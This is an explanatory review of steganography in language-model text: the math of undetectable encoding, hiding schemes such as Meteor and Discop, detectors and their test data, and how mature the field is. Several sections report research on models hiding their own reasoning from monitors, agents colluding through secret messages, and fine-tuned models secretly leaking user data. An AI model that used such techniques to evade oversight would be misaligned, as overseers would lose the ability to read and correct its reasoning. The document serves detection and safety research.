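# Hidden messages in language model text: how well established the research is, and what it means for detection

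## What a hidden channel in a language model is, and what would count as validation

A large language model writes by continuing the text it already has. It can continue almost any passage in several acceptable ways, so its choice of words can carry a second message. A reader who knows the encoding rule can recover that message, while everyone else sees an ordinary paragraph. Steganography is the practice of hiding the existence of a message inside an innocent-looking carrier, and linguistic steganography uses text as the carrier. "Covert channel" is a broader term for any way of passing information that the people overseeing a system did not intend and do not see.

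*On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) traces the practice of hiding messages to antiquity, when the Greeks received a warning of Xerxes' plans underneath the wax of a writing tablet. Language models make it easy to produce fluent text in which to hide messages, and they may also hide messages of their own. That possibility worries AI developers, because much of their oversight consists of reading what their models write.

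### How a choice of words carries a bit

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. A separate sampling routine draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* that most hiding methods that use language models work only with these probabilities and do not depend on how the model computed them.

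Suppose a language model is filling the blank in "The last bus had gone, so we ___ home" and gives "walked" and "cycled" a probability of one half each. Two people agree beforehand that "walked" means 0 and "cycled" means 1. Instead of drawing a word at random, the sender picks the one that matches the bit to be sent, and the receiver reads the bit from the word. The sentence is as natural as it would otherwise be. If the sender's bits look random, as encrypted bits do, each word also appears half the time over many such sentences, exactly as in ordinary output. If the probabilities were 0.9 for "walked" and 0.1 for "cycled", the same rule would produce "cycled" five times as often as in ordinary output, and someone with enough samples could notice. Much of the technical literature is about avoiding that distortion.

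Some codes don't use probabilities. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a word with an even number of letters stands for 0 and a word with an odd number stands for 1. Under this code, "Take the small bus from town and relax", whose words have 4, 3, 5, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 5 letters, spells 01110011, the standard computer code for the letter "s".

The hidden message is called the payload, and researchers usually measure its size in bits. Text that carries a payload is called stegotext, and ordinary text without one is called cover text. Both terms date from the first international workshop on information hiding, in 1996.

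### The prisoners and the warden

The standard example of a hidden channel comes from a paper that Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories presented in 1983 and published in 1984. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape, but they can exchange messages only through the warden's agents. The warden allows this only if he can read every message and finds it harmless, so the prisoners must hide their plan in messages that look harmless. Later authors named the sender Alice and the receiver Bob. The warden is whoever inspects the text for hidden messages, called a "monitor" or "auditor" in some papers on AI. Detecting hidden messages is called steganalysis.

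The story represented a real problem that was classified at the time. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities, and each needed to be sure that the other's sensors sent home only agreed facts, such as the number of missiles, and not the missiles' location. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes the simplest way to cheat, which uses two different ciphertexts that decrypt to the same approved message. The host country decrypts whichever one is sent and finds the message it expected. The receiver also notes which ciphertext was sent and so learns one extra bit, just as a reader could from the choice between "walked" and "cycled".

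Anderson and Petitcolas borrow a rule from cryptography and assume that the warden knows the method. Security then depends entirely on a secret key that the two prisoners, Alice and Bob, share and the warden lacks. The word-length code fails this standard because a warden who has heard of it can count letters as well as Bob can.

Three neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with steganography.

- Encryption makes a message unreadable but leaves it in plain sight, and in Simmons's prison an unreadable message is already enough for punishment. The two combine well: Alice can encrypt her message first and then hide the result.
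- Watermarking marks a work so that someone can later show where it came from. Everyone may know that the mark is there. An attacker succeeds by making the mark useless, whereas a warden succeeds against steganography merely by noticing it.
- A side channel leaks information as a by-product, with nobody encoding anything. The timing of a chatbot's encrypted replies might hint at their length, for instance. If a sender varies the timing according to a code, it becomes a covert channel.

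Wardens also differ in what they may do. A passive warden only reads the text, while an active warden can also change it, as wartime postal censors did. Anderson and Petitcolas describe one censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, which drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?" Other censors deleted innocent-looking sentences at random, according to Hopper, Langford and von Ahn in *Provably Secure Steganography*. Today, a second model can paraphrase a text to destroy any hidden message while keeping the meaning. An active warden can block a message without learning whether there was one, so successful rewriting doesn't show that the warden can detect hidden messages.

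### Three situations under one name

Research on "steganography in language models" covers at least three arrangements, and they differ in who does the hiding.

People can use a language model as a tool for hiding messages. *Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Ziegler, Deng and Rush, 2019) describes a program built around GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that uses the secret message instead of a random draw to choose each token. In the paper's example, the text begins with "Once", the only possible next tokens are "upon" and "I", and the message determines which one follows. Alice, the sender, and Bob, the receiver, have the same model, so Bob can recover the message by running the procedure backwards. The model only supplies the probabilities, and it hides nothing when other people use it without the program.

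Alternatively, someone can tamper with the model. Developers usually fine-tune a trained model, which means continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples to change its behaviour. An attacker can do the same and pass the altered model on. *TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) showed in the laboratory that such a model can leak short secrets from the material its user gives it, which makes the user an unwitting sender. But the user or their employer may have a copy of the model, and can then examine more than its output. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) found traces of the hidden secret in the internal activity of models fine-tuned in this way.

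In the remaining case, the model itself hides the information, and may do so without being asked. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer (called chain of thought), and developers read these steps to check what a model is doing. Encoded reasoning is written reasoning that helps the model that wrote it but hides its content from other readers. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, deliberately built a small example. Their task required the model to work out the year of a US presidential election. They trained it to open its answer with one of 18 stock sentences, which looked like padding to a reader but each stood for one year, and to use that sentence when choosing the rest of the answer.

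In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025), by contrast, the researchers did not give the model a code. They penalised certain strings in its reasoning during training, and it learned to write others instead while still solving the task by the same method.

A model might also hide messages meant for other models. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, call this secret collusion. They argue that it could arise without any intent to deceive, if training rewards a goal that agents reach more easily by coordinating and penalises them only when the coordination is visible. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, treat such messages and encoded reasoning as related but distinct. The distinction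 matters in practice because a model that encodes its own reasoning already knows the code when it reads the text back, while two separate models must first arrive at the same code. They could do so through instructions, through shared training or by happening to pick the same obvious code.

Results do not carry over easily from one arrangement to another, so a very good hiding program is weak evidence about what a model can do unaided. The program that Ziegler and colleagues wrote controls how each token is drawn. In ordinary use, a model only sets the probabilities, and a separate sampling routine draws the token. To send a chosen bit, the model would have to shift its probabilities towards a word that encodes that bit. Doing this without leaving a statistical trace would require further abilities, which Motwani and colleagues say include simulating its own probabilities.

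Classical detection compares a suspect text with text known to be clean. Anwar and colleagues point out that a warden cannot do this for a model's reasoning, because collecting clean examples would require already being able to tell which reasoning is clean.

### Five claims inside the word "validated"

People who ask whether research on hidden channels is validated may mean any of five claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

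1. Such channels are possible in principle. The evidence is mathematical proof, and a proof is as good as its assumptions. Hopper and colleagues, for example, proved that secure steganography exists if certain standard cryptographic functions do, but they warn that their protocols assume a perfect source of innocent messages to draw on, which a human writer might not be.

2. Working systems exist. Here the evidence is software that carries a payload through real text at a stated rate, with its failures counted. Mundane things go wrong. If the receiver's software cuts the text into different tokens from the sender's, "anything" into "any" and "thing" for instance, the message can come out garbled.

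3. Current models can do it themselves, without an outside program choosing the tokens. This calls for experiments on the models, and the usual score is end-to-end recovery, which asks only whether the receiver gets the right message.

4. It happens in systems in use. No laboratory demonstration can settle this. It takes observation of deployed models, together with some way of excluding innocent explanations for odd wording. Evidence against it needs a method as well. Roger and Greenblatt reason that if a model's accuracy depended on hidden steps, paraphrasing its reasoning should lower that accuracy.

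5. Wardens can detect it at a tolerable error rate. This requires tests on both stegotext and clean text, because a detector that flags everything never misses a message.

Much of the evidence about models' own abilities rests on end-to-end recovery, which deserves some suspicion because the recovery score alone does not show why a transmission failed or succeeded. Tailor and colleagues collected 7,200 texts in which three commercial models had tried to hide a message. In 168 of them, a checking program could reconstruct a message that the receiving model had missed, so a failed transmission does not show that the sender failed. Nor does a successful recovery show that the text contained exactly that message. When the researchers edited 58 texts to change one letter of the hidden message, the receiving model, Gemini-3.5-Flash, returned the original message in 44 cases and the edited one in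 only four. When they replaced the whole message, it returned the new one in 48 cases out of 49. The model was evidently reading something in the text, and probably correcting what looked like a misspelling.

The tolerable error rate for a detector depends on how rare hidden messages are. Suppose that ten texts in a million carry one, and that a detector catches 99% of these but also wrongly flags 1% of clean texts (its false positive rate). In a million texts, it will flag about ten that carry a hidden message and about 10,000 that don't, so about one alarm in a thousand is real. The same detector could be quite useful on a small set of texts already under suspicion.

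Each of the five claims needs its own evidence. Software can hide messages well even if models are bad at it, and models may be able to hide messages without ever doing so in practice. Proof that hiding is possible can even be evidence that detection will fail. A "perfectly secure" method produces stegotext with exactly the same distribution as cover text, so a warden who has only the text can do no better than guess.

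We can also judge the field as a whole by whether it has four things expected of a mature science. The first is agreed definitions, so that "steganography" means the same thing in different papers. The second is shared benchmarks, which are common sets of texts and tasks for comparing rival methods under the same conditions. The third is replication by people who did not invent the method, which depends on openness. Anderson and Petitcolas complained in 1998 that many sellers of copyright marking systems kept their mechanisms under non-disclosure agreements, which left outsiders little to test. The fourth is known error rates, measured on the kind of text a detector will be used on as well as the kind it was trained on. A field can have all of this for one of the three situations and very little of it for another.

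## What has been proved about hiding messages in text

The theorems are the best-established part of this field. Since 1998, researchers have defined what makes a hidden message undetectable, proved that undetectable schemes exist, and built several programs that hide messages this way using ordinary language models. The proofs depend on precise assumptions about what the warden, the party looking for hidden messages, knows.

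### Two definitions of an undetectable message

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, the full version of a 1998 workshop paper, treats the warden's job as a choice between two explanations of a text. Either an ordinary process produced it, with some probability distribution P over possible texts, or a hiding scheme did, with a distribution Q. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two are:

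D(P‖Q) = the sum, over every possible text x, of P(x) × log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is how many times more likely the text x is if it is innocent than if it hides a message. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over innocent texts, so it measures how much evidence of innocence, in bits, such a text provides on average. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Cachin calls a scheme ε-secure if the divergence is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

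Cachin's warden only reads messages. He knows both distributions exactly, has unlimited computing power and lacks only the secret key. A scheme that hides messages from him therefore hides them from any weaker reader too. But Alice, the sender, usually has to know P as well, and nobody knows the exact distribution of human email.

Hopper and colleagues dropped that requirement in 2002. In their definition nobody needs to know the distribution, but everyone can draw samples from it. The warden first collects as many innocent messages as he likes. He then receives a black box and feeds it secret messages of his own choosing. The box either hides them using the key or ignores them and returns ordinary text, and he must work out which. The scheme is secure if no warden with a realistic amount of computing time does noticeably better than chance. ("Noticeably" has an exact meaning: as the key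 gets longer, his advantage must shrink faster than one over any polynomial in its length.)

They then proved that a simple scheme, which others had already described in similar form, meets this definition. For each bit, Alice draws a block of ordinary text and applies a keyed function that turns the block into 0 or 1. If the result matches her bit, she sends the block. Otherwise she draws a second block and sends it whether or not it matches. Up to about three bits in eight come out wrong, so she adds an error-correcting code. To a warden without the key, the function looks random, and the blocks she sends look like any others. The scheme needs a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Hopper and colleagues also showed the converse, that any secure scheme yields a one-way function. Secure steganography is therefore possible if and only if one-way functions exist,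 and most of modern cryptography already depends on them.

### A biased code from the warden's side

A small example shows how much a non-zero divergence helps a warden. Suppose a model has four possible next tokens, A to D. Alice labels each with a string of bits and picks the token whose label matches the next bits of her encrypted message. The labels form a prefix code, meaning that no label is the beginning of another, so Bob, the receiver, can always tell where one ends.

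| Token | Model's probability | Label | Probability when hiding random bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B | 0.2 | 10 | 1/4 |
| C | 0.1 | 110 | 1/8 |
| D | 0.1 | 111 | 1/8 |

The divergence is 0.6 × log₂(1.2) + 0.4 × log₂(0.8), or about 0.029 bits per token. With natural logarithms, it is 0.020 nats per token.

A second measure, total variation distance, is the largest gap between the two distributions' probabilities for any one event. Here that event is "the token is not A", which has probability 0.4 in clean text and 0.5 in stegotext, so the distance is 0.10. The warden's best test on a single token is to raise the alarm whenever it isn't A. He then catches half of the hidden messages and wrongly flags 40% of clean texts. If half of all texts carry a message, he is right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing at random.

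By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence in nats. Here that bound is √(0.020/2), or about 0.10. A small divergence therefore limits how well any possible test can distinguish text with a hidden message from ordinary text.

But Alice needs more than one token. Suppose the model offers the same four probabilities 100 times in a row. The divergences add up to 2.9 bits, or 2.0 nats, and Pinsker's ceiling rises to 1, so it no longer limits how well the warden can detect stegotexts. He can count the tokens other than A, expecting about 40 in a clean text and about 50 in a stegotext, with a standard deviation of about 5 for each. If he raises the alarm at 45 or more, he catches about 86% of the stegotexts and wrongly flags about 18% of the clean texts. With 1,000 tokens and an alarm at 450, both error rates are below 0.1%.

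Cachin uses a standard result, Stein's lemma, to describe how detection improves as the number of tokens grows. If the warden keeps his false positive rate fixed, the lowest miss rate he can achieve shrinks roughly as 2^(−nD), where n is the number of tokens and D is the divergence per token. In the example, the miss rate halves about every 34 tokens.

This code distorts the model's output most where one token is almost certain to come next. In *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, Yan and Murawaki (2026) give the example of a sentence in which that token is "coli". The code still labels "coli" 0, so it picks a different token half the time.

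Gaure, Koffas and colleagues (2025), in *L2 · M = C2 Large Language Models Are Covert Channels*, measured the trade-off between hiding more bits and avoiding detection on real models. Their scheme splits the possible tokens into two groups of nearly equal total probability, uses the next bit of the message to choose a group, and splits that group again if it can. A looser tolerance for "nearly equal" hides more bits but biases the choice of tokens more. Their warden knows the model and its settings, and checks whether the tokens are as surprising, on average, as they should be. In texts of 1,000 tokens, Llama-2 could carry about 0.9 bits per token with little risk of an alarm, although the test flagged only results with less than a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in text with no hidden message. With about a million tokens, the bias stayed visible until the rate fell below roughly 0.5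 bits per token, and was still faintly visible at 0.46.

As a rule of thumb, a warden needs on the order of 1/d² samples to detect a scheme, where d is the total variation distance. This is about 100 tokens in the example above, and about a million for a scheme with a distance of 0.001. A slightly biased scheme can therefore be safe for one short message but not for a long correspondence.

### How later schemes removed the bias

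Sampling software typically draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose range contains it. In the example, A's range is 0 to 0.6, B's is 0.6 to 0.8, C's is 0.8 to 0.9 and D's is the rest. Encrypted bits look random, so Alice can read them as a binary fraction and use that in place of the random number without changing any token's probability. Bob runs the same model, so he can tell from the chosen token which range the number fell in. The difficult part is turning that range back into bits.

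In *Meteor*, Kaptchuk, Jois and colleagues (2021) have each token carry the leading binary digits that all the numbers in its stretch share. Every number from 0.9 to 1 begins 0.111 in binary, so Bob gets three bits from D. He gets two from C and one from B. Numbers below 0.6 can begin with 0.0 or 0.1, so he gets none from A, the most likely token. The average in this example is 0.7 bits per token. Before the next token, Alice disguises the remaining bits with new randomness, because reusing the old randomness could expose a pattern. Kaptchuk and colleagues proved that Meteor is computationally secure, meaning that no efficient warden can tell its output from the model's ordinary output.

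Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) characterised all perfectly secure schemes in terms of couplings in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, published at a machine learning conference in 2023. A coupling is a joint distribution of two things whose separate distributions are fixed in advance, in this case the encrypted message and the text. In one coupling of a single bit with the four tokens, Alice always sends A if the bit is 0. If it is 1, she sends A with probability 0.2, B with 0.4, C with 0.2 and D with 0.2. Both bits are equally likely, so A appears 60% of the time, B 20%, and C and D 10% each, exactly as in clean text. If Bob sees B, C or D, he knows the bit was 1. If he sees A, 0 is five times as likely as 1, and later tokens can resolve the uncertainty.

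The paper proves that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it works through a coupling, and that it conveys the most information when the coupling has the least possible entropy, or leftover randomness. Computing the best coupling exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known, but fast approximations come within one bit of the minimum entropy. They still reproduce the text's distribution exactly, so Alice loses some payload but no security.

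Discop, which Ding and colleagues published in 2023, uses what they call distribution copies. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) summarises the idea. Alice and Bob share a stream of pseudo-random numbers, which a program generates from their key. To send a 0, Alice uses the next number as it is. To send a 1, she first adds one half, wrapping round at 1. Either way the number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the tokens keep their probabilities. Bob works out both candidate tokens and sees which one she sent. If both numbers land on the same token, that step carries no part of the message. This happens 20% of the time in the example because A's stretch is longer than one half. *SparSamp* (2025) describes a variant that carries more bits but takes longer, because it breaks the choice of token into a tree of two-way choices.

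Yan and Murawaki's range coding treats the message as one whole number. A 16-bit message is a number from 0 to 65,535, and each token narrows the range in which Bob must look for it, in proportion to the token's probability. In the plain version, a token with probability 0.65 is assigned the range from 0 to 42,598.4. That range contains 42,599 whole numbers, so the token is chosen with probability very slightly above 0.65. The error grows once the range has shrunk to a few whole numbers. To remove it, Alice shifts her number at every step by a shared pseudo-random fraction of the current range, wrapping round at the end. The shifted number is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, so each token is chosen with exactly its own probability. Bob undoes the shifts in reverse order.

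Yan and Murawaki ran their method and its predecessors on GPT-2, hiding 128 random bits in each of 1,000 texts per method. "Arithmetic coding" is the method Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019.

| Method | Average divergence (bits per token) | Payload (bits per token) | Share of available entropy used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding | 0.002 | 5.86 | 99.8% |
| Meteor | 0.042 | 4.17 | 72.0% |
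| Minimum entropy coupling | 0 | 4.16 | 71.4% |
| Discop | 0 | 2.31 | 39.3% |
| Discop, tree version | 0 | 5.58 | 95.2% |
| Range coding with shifts | 0 | 5.93 | 99.98% |

The zero divergence figures come from mathematical analysis of the methods. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also estimated the divergence of their own method in practice and found it about as small as the computer's rounding error.

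Meteor's figure is higher than the prefix code's in the example, which is odd because Meteor has a security proof. The proof rules out any difference that an efficient warden could detect, but such a warden could detect a difference of this size by adding it up over a few hundred tokens. Yan and Murawaki attribute the figure to the way Meteor encodes its intervals. Perhaps the proof describes an ideal version with exact probabilities, while the measurement comes from a program that rounds them.

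The "perfect" security of Discop and range coding also depends on limits to the warden's computing power. Both take their shared random numbers from a generator that stretches a short key, and a warden with unlimited computing power could try every key. With such a generator, the guarantee is computational, like that of Hopper and colleagues, and the zero means that the encoding itself adds no bias.

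### Why entropy limits the payload

Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is, and for the four tokens it is 1.57 bits. The prefix code exceeded this, carrying 1.75 bits per token, only by making the text more random than the model would have. A perfectly secure scheme can't do that, because its stegotext has the same distribution as clean text and therefore the same entropy. Bob cannot learn more bits from a text than its entropy, so in this example a perfectly secure scheme lets Alice send at least 0.18 fewer bits per token than the prefix code.

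Early schemes with perfect security hid far less than the theoretical limit. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, Wang and Moulin note that the rates of these schemes tended to zero, and prove that much higher rates are possible. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes a scheme whose payload approaches the entropy as the blocks of text get longer, for sources in which each symbol depends only on a limited number of earlier ones. Range coding now achieves nearly 100% of the entropy on a real language model, but Yan and Murawaki support this figure with experiments and an informal argument rather than a full proof.

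Entropy varies from one point in a text to another. Kaptchuk and colleagues give the example of "The largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus", where the next token is almost certainly "Rex" and so can't be used to hide a bit. Older schemes, including the one that Hopper and colleagues proved secure, need a minimum amount of entropy in every block and can fail at such points. Meteor instead hides fewer bits where the next token is more predictable.

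The supply of entropy also depends on the model and its settings. Yan and Murawaki had about 5.9 bits per token with GPT-2 when they allowed its whole vocabulary. Gaure and colleagues had only about 1.15 with Llama-2 after excluding the least likely tokens. At full efficiency, hiding a 128-bit key would take about 22 tokens in the first case and about 111 in the second. A system that always outputs the most likely token has no entropy for a given prompt, so Alice could not hide anything in its token choices without changing the output.

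### How far the impossibility result reaches

A warden who sees only the text can do no better than guess against a perfectly secure scheme, even if he knows the exact cover distribution. More computing power, a better classifier or a longer text won't help him. If he thought beforehand that one sender in ten was hiding something, reading the text gives him no reason to change that estimate. In a small test, Yan and Murawaki asked three people to sort 250 stegotexts and 250 clean texts for each of three models. The participants were right between 46.6% and 50.6% of the time.

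This result applies only to the best schemes. It doesn't protect a sender who uses a worse one, or imply that a model inventing its own code would find a good one. A warden who knows the distributions will detect a biased scheme if he sees enough text, but the distributions are hard to know. The warden in the example could use token counts only because he knew that A should appear 60% of the time. For a real text, he would need the model, its settings and the prompt. Gaure and colleagues think that a warden without such knowledge may find detection virtually impossible even when the scheme has some bias.

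The cover distribution must also match the real traffic on the channel. Cachin gives the example of a cover distribution made of random bits. An encrypted message would be perfectly secure under it, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. Language models have a subtler version of this problem. Yan and Murawaki split the distance between stegotext and real traffic into the distance from real traffic to the model's ordinary output and the distance from that output to the stegotext. The proofs bring only the second distance to zero. Kaptchuk and colleagues say that Meteor's output is not indistinguishable from real human communication. If someone posts it on a forum where people write their own messages, any method that recognises machine-written text can still flag it. This weakness disappears where readers expect a model's output, as they do from a chatbot.

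Assumptions of this kind are unavoidable. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* shows that steganography faces basic computational limits without any assumptions about the source of innocent texts.

A warden who can change the text is in a much stronger position than one who can only read it. Hopper and colleagues observe that he could replace every message with a new one drawn from the same channel, which would destroy anything hidden in the original. They prove that some schemes survive tampering, but only when the warden can alter just a limited part of each message. Paraphrasing a whole text may well exceed that limit, and a proof of zero divergence does not show that a hidden message would survive it.

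The theorems also don't cover a warden who has other evidence. He might find the key or the hiding software on Alice's computer, or examine the model for drift caused by fine-tuning. He might also watch what the reader does with the text. The steganographic gap of Anwar and colleagues measures how much more a text helps a reader who knows the code than one who doesn't, and it can be positive even for a perfectly secure scheme.

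### Practical obstacles

Bob can decode the message only if he reproduces Alice's probabilities at every step, and much of the recent engineering literature is about how this can fail.

The best-known failure is inconsistent tokenization. If Bob's program splits the text into different tokens from Alice's, it looks up the wrong probabilities from then on. One remedy is to remove ambiguous tokens from the choice, but this changes the distribution and brings back the bias. SyncPool, a 2025 method, groups tokens that could be confused and uses a shared pseudo-random generator to choose within each group. Bob then always recovers the message, and the distribution is unchanged. But the choice within a group carries no message bits, and Yan and colleagues report that the payload falls to zero if SyncPool is applied to a model's entire vocabulary. Their survey lists combining an exact distribution,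 guaranteed recovery and little computation as an open problem.

Yan and colleagues cite findings that hosted models do not always produce the same probabilities for the same prompt. A tiny difference can move the boundary between two stretches of the line and put Alice's number on the wrong side, and Bob may then misread everything after it. Even on their own machines, Yan and Murawaki needed high-precision arithmetic to avoid decoding errors. Most schemes also require both parties to have the model's full probabilities, which rules out many commercial services.

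Bob must also know the prompt, because it affects every probability. If he and the sender always use the same prompt, every message covers the same topic in the same style, regardless of the conversation it is supposed to belong to. They could change the prompt each time, but then they would need another secure channel to share it.

The point where the text stops can also help the warden. Yan and colleagues note that in current experiments the text usually stops as soon as the program has hidden the whole message, often in an obviously unnatural place. The proofs cover the choice of each token, but not the decision to stop. Alice could let the model finish its sentence normally, but Bob would then need to know where the hidden message ends. Range coding already requires them to agree on the message's length in advance.

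## What the published literature shows about the field's maturity

Researchers have proposed many hiding schemes, but only a handful come with proofs. In their August 2026 survey, Yan and colleagues count 148 hiding methods, 60 detection methods, 23 measures of how well a hiding method performs and nine open challenges.

Yan and colleagues sorted the methods into families and recorded what each one needs, such as access to a model's probabilities, and how its inventors tested it. Of the hiding methods, 95 are modern generative ones, which write new text to carry the payload. The earliest is a 2017 scheme by Fang, Jaggi and Argyraki. Most of the others alter an existing text. About 20 of them hide bits in spacing, fonts or invisible characters, even though Yan and colleagues place such methods outside linguistic steganography. The detectors all use neural networks and date from 2019 or later,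 so the count leaves out purely statistical tests. Yan and colleagues don't describe how they searched for papers, which makes it hard to judge how many they missed.

The survey includes a comparison with four earlier ones. The oldest is *A Review on Text Steganography Techniques* by Majeed, Sulaiman and colleagues (2021), followed by *Generative Linguistic Steganography* by Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2022), a 2023 review by Badawy and colleagues, and a 2024 book chapter by Wu and colleagues.

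| Survey | Hiding methods | Detection methods | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majeed and colleagues | 50 | none | none |
| Xiang and colleagues | 37 | none | 11 |
| Badawy and colleagues | 18 | none | 12 |
| Wu and colleagues | 28 | 29 | 8 |
| Yan and colleagues | 148 | 60 | 23 |

Only one of the four reviews covers detectors. The comparison omits a fifth review, *State-of-the-art Advances of Deep-learning Linguistic Steganalysis Research* by Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), which covers 28 neural detectors.

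### Growth since 2017

These surveys differ in scope, so their totals say little about growth. The dates of the methods are a better guide.

| Years | Generative hiding methods | Detection methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | 22 | 13 |
| 2022–2023 | 17 | 21 |
| 2024 | 20 | 9 |
| 2025–2026 | 36 | 17 |

(The caption to the survey's own chart calls the first period "before 2021" and the last "after 2025", but its dated list puts 2021 in the first and 2025 in the last.)

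Researchers published about four generative hiding methods a year up to 2021, and 29 in 2025. The number of new detectors has changed little since 2022, with ten that year, eleven in 2023, nine in 2024 and thirteen in 2025. New detectors outnumbered new generative hiding methods in 2022 and 2023, but there were more hiding methods than detectors in 2024. The figures for 2026, seven hiding methods and four detectors, cover only part of the year.

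One likely reason for the difference is that most hiding methods need only a model's probabilities, so adapting them to a new model takes little work. A neural detector has to learn from examples, and new ones must be generated for each new kind of stegotext.

Yan and colleagues identify five shifts in how people hide messages:

- **From altering a text to generating one, since 2019.** Older methods swapped synonyms or rearranged sentences, and an existing text offers few places to do that. A generative method can use almost any word.
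- **From rules of thumb to proofs, since 2021.** Inventors increasingly try to keep the model's distribution unchanged.
- **From full access to limited access, since 2024.** A few newer schemes work through a commercial service that doesn't reveal the model's probabilities, or need a model only at the sender's end.
- **From secrecy alone to several goals at once, since 2022.** Inventors now also try to improve payload, speed and resistance to tampering.
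- **From the quality of the text to engineering problems, since 2022.** The main examples are mismatched tokens and models whose probabilities vary from run to run.

The fourth shift is easy to see in the surveys. In 2022, Xiang and colleagues judged methods only by secrecy and capacity, and left resistance to tampering to research on watermarks. The shift to limited access has barely begun. Yan and colleagues describe it elsewhere in their survey as almost unexplored, and list the dependence on full access to a model as an open challenge.

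They also report that the field still lacks ready-to-use software, which presumably holds back wardens as well as senders. Another challenge they list is legal. Meta's Llama licences and the OpenRAIL licences forbid users to pass off a model's output as human writing, which much of linguistic steganography does.

### Detectors and their test material

Yan and colleagues class most generative hiding methods as adaptable to large language models, but only five of the 60 detectors. A hiding method counts as adaptable if it can use a large model's probabilities, while the five detectors count because they use a large model to do the detecting. The other 55 can be applied to text that a large model wrote, though they may not work very well. According to *Linguistic Steganalysis via LLMs* (2024), which presents one of the five, earlier neural detectors performed well on "ideal datasets", but messages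 hidden with large models are much harder to find.

All five detection papers are recent. *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis* (2024) fine-tunes open models to detect hidden messages, and *STLC-KG*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, adds a database of common-sense facts to catch illogical social media posts. Another method gives ChatGPT up to 32 labelled examples and asks it to classify a new sentence. The newest of the five appeared in a journal of social and management sciences, an unusual place to publish a security tool.

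Most of the test material is older than the models. Forty-six of the 60 detectors use a 2009 collection of 1.6 million tweets, 43 use a 2011 collection of up to 50,000 film reviews, and 31 use a 2017 collection of American news articles. Researchers assembled the tweets and reviews to study whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion. None of the three collections contains a chatbot's answers or a model's written reasoning, the kinds of text an AI developer would want to check.

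Researchers usually take their clean examples from these collections of human-written sentences. They make the stegotexts by giving a hiding program the opening words of those sentences and letting it write the rest. A detector can therefore score well by learning to recognise machine-written text, even if it finds no trace of a hidden message. Such a detector might raise an alarm on nearly every reply from a chatbot, whose clean output is also machine-written.

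Developers of detectors and of hiding methods also test against each other's older work. Wang and colleagues compare detectors on two hiding schemes, from 2017 and 2019. Against the 2019 scheme, accuracy ranges from 74% to 94% on tweets and from 78% to 98% on film reviews. Both schemes distort the model's probabilities, so a warden can't expect similar results against the unbiased schemes that followed. Inventors of hiding methods most often test them against five detectors, four from 2019 and one from 2020. A newer detector may still catch a hiding method that gets past all five.

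A small group of people developed many of these methods. Zhongliang Yang, who co-wrote the survey, is the first author of the papers on three of the five detectors and on the 2019 hiding scheme.

Most of the nine open challenges listed are likewise problems for someone hiding a message, such as low capacity or text that stops abruptly, and none is specifically about building better detectors.

### Research on models that hide their own messages

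Nearly all of this work concerns people who use a model as a tool. More recently, AI safety researchers have studied what models can hide by themselves and what an attacker can train them to hide. This research began around 2023 with Roger and Greenblatt's experiments. As late as 2024, *Steganography in Large Language Models* presented the first demonstration that training pressure can indirectly produce robust secret collusion, and described this as filling a "crucial gap in the literature".

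Reference lists give a rough idea of how many of these papers exist, which Yan and colleagues do not count. Tailor and colleagues, who review both literatures, discuss ten that clearly belong here and a few borderline cases. The older literature has 95 generative hiding methods and 60 detectors, so it is at least ten times as large.

Five of the ten papers were published in the proceedings of peer-reviewed conferences. Motwani and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2024. The study of models that learned to disguise penalised strings in their reasoning appeared at the same conference in 2025, according to the references in *Despite Instructions* (2026). Meier and colleagues published at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, and *Hidden in Plain Text* by Mathew and colleagues appeared at a similar conference. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* appeared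 at ICML, another large machine learning conference, in 2026.

Two more papers, *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* and the one by Anwar and colleagues, are on the programme of a third such conference, ICLR, but that programme also includes workshops with lighter review. Tailor and colleagues cite the remaining three, including the one by Roger and Greenblatt, as preprints. Safety researchers also argue on public forums, and Anwar and colleagues cite posts from two of these forums alongside conference papers.

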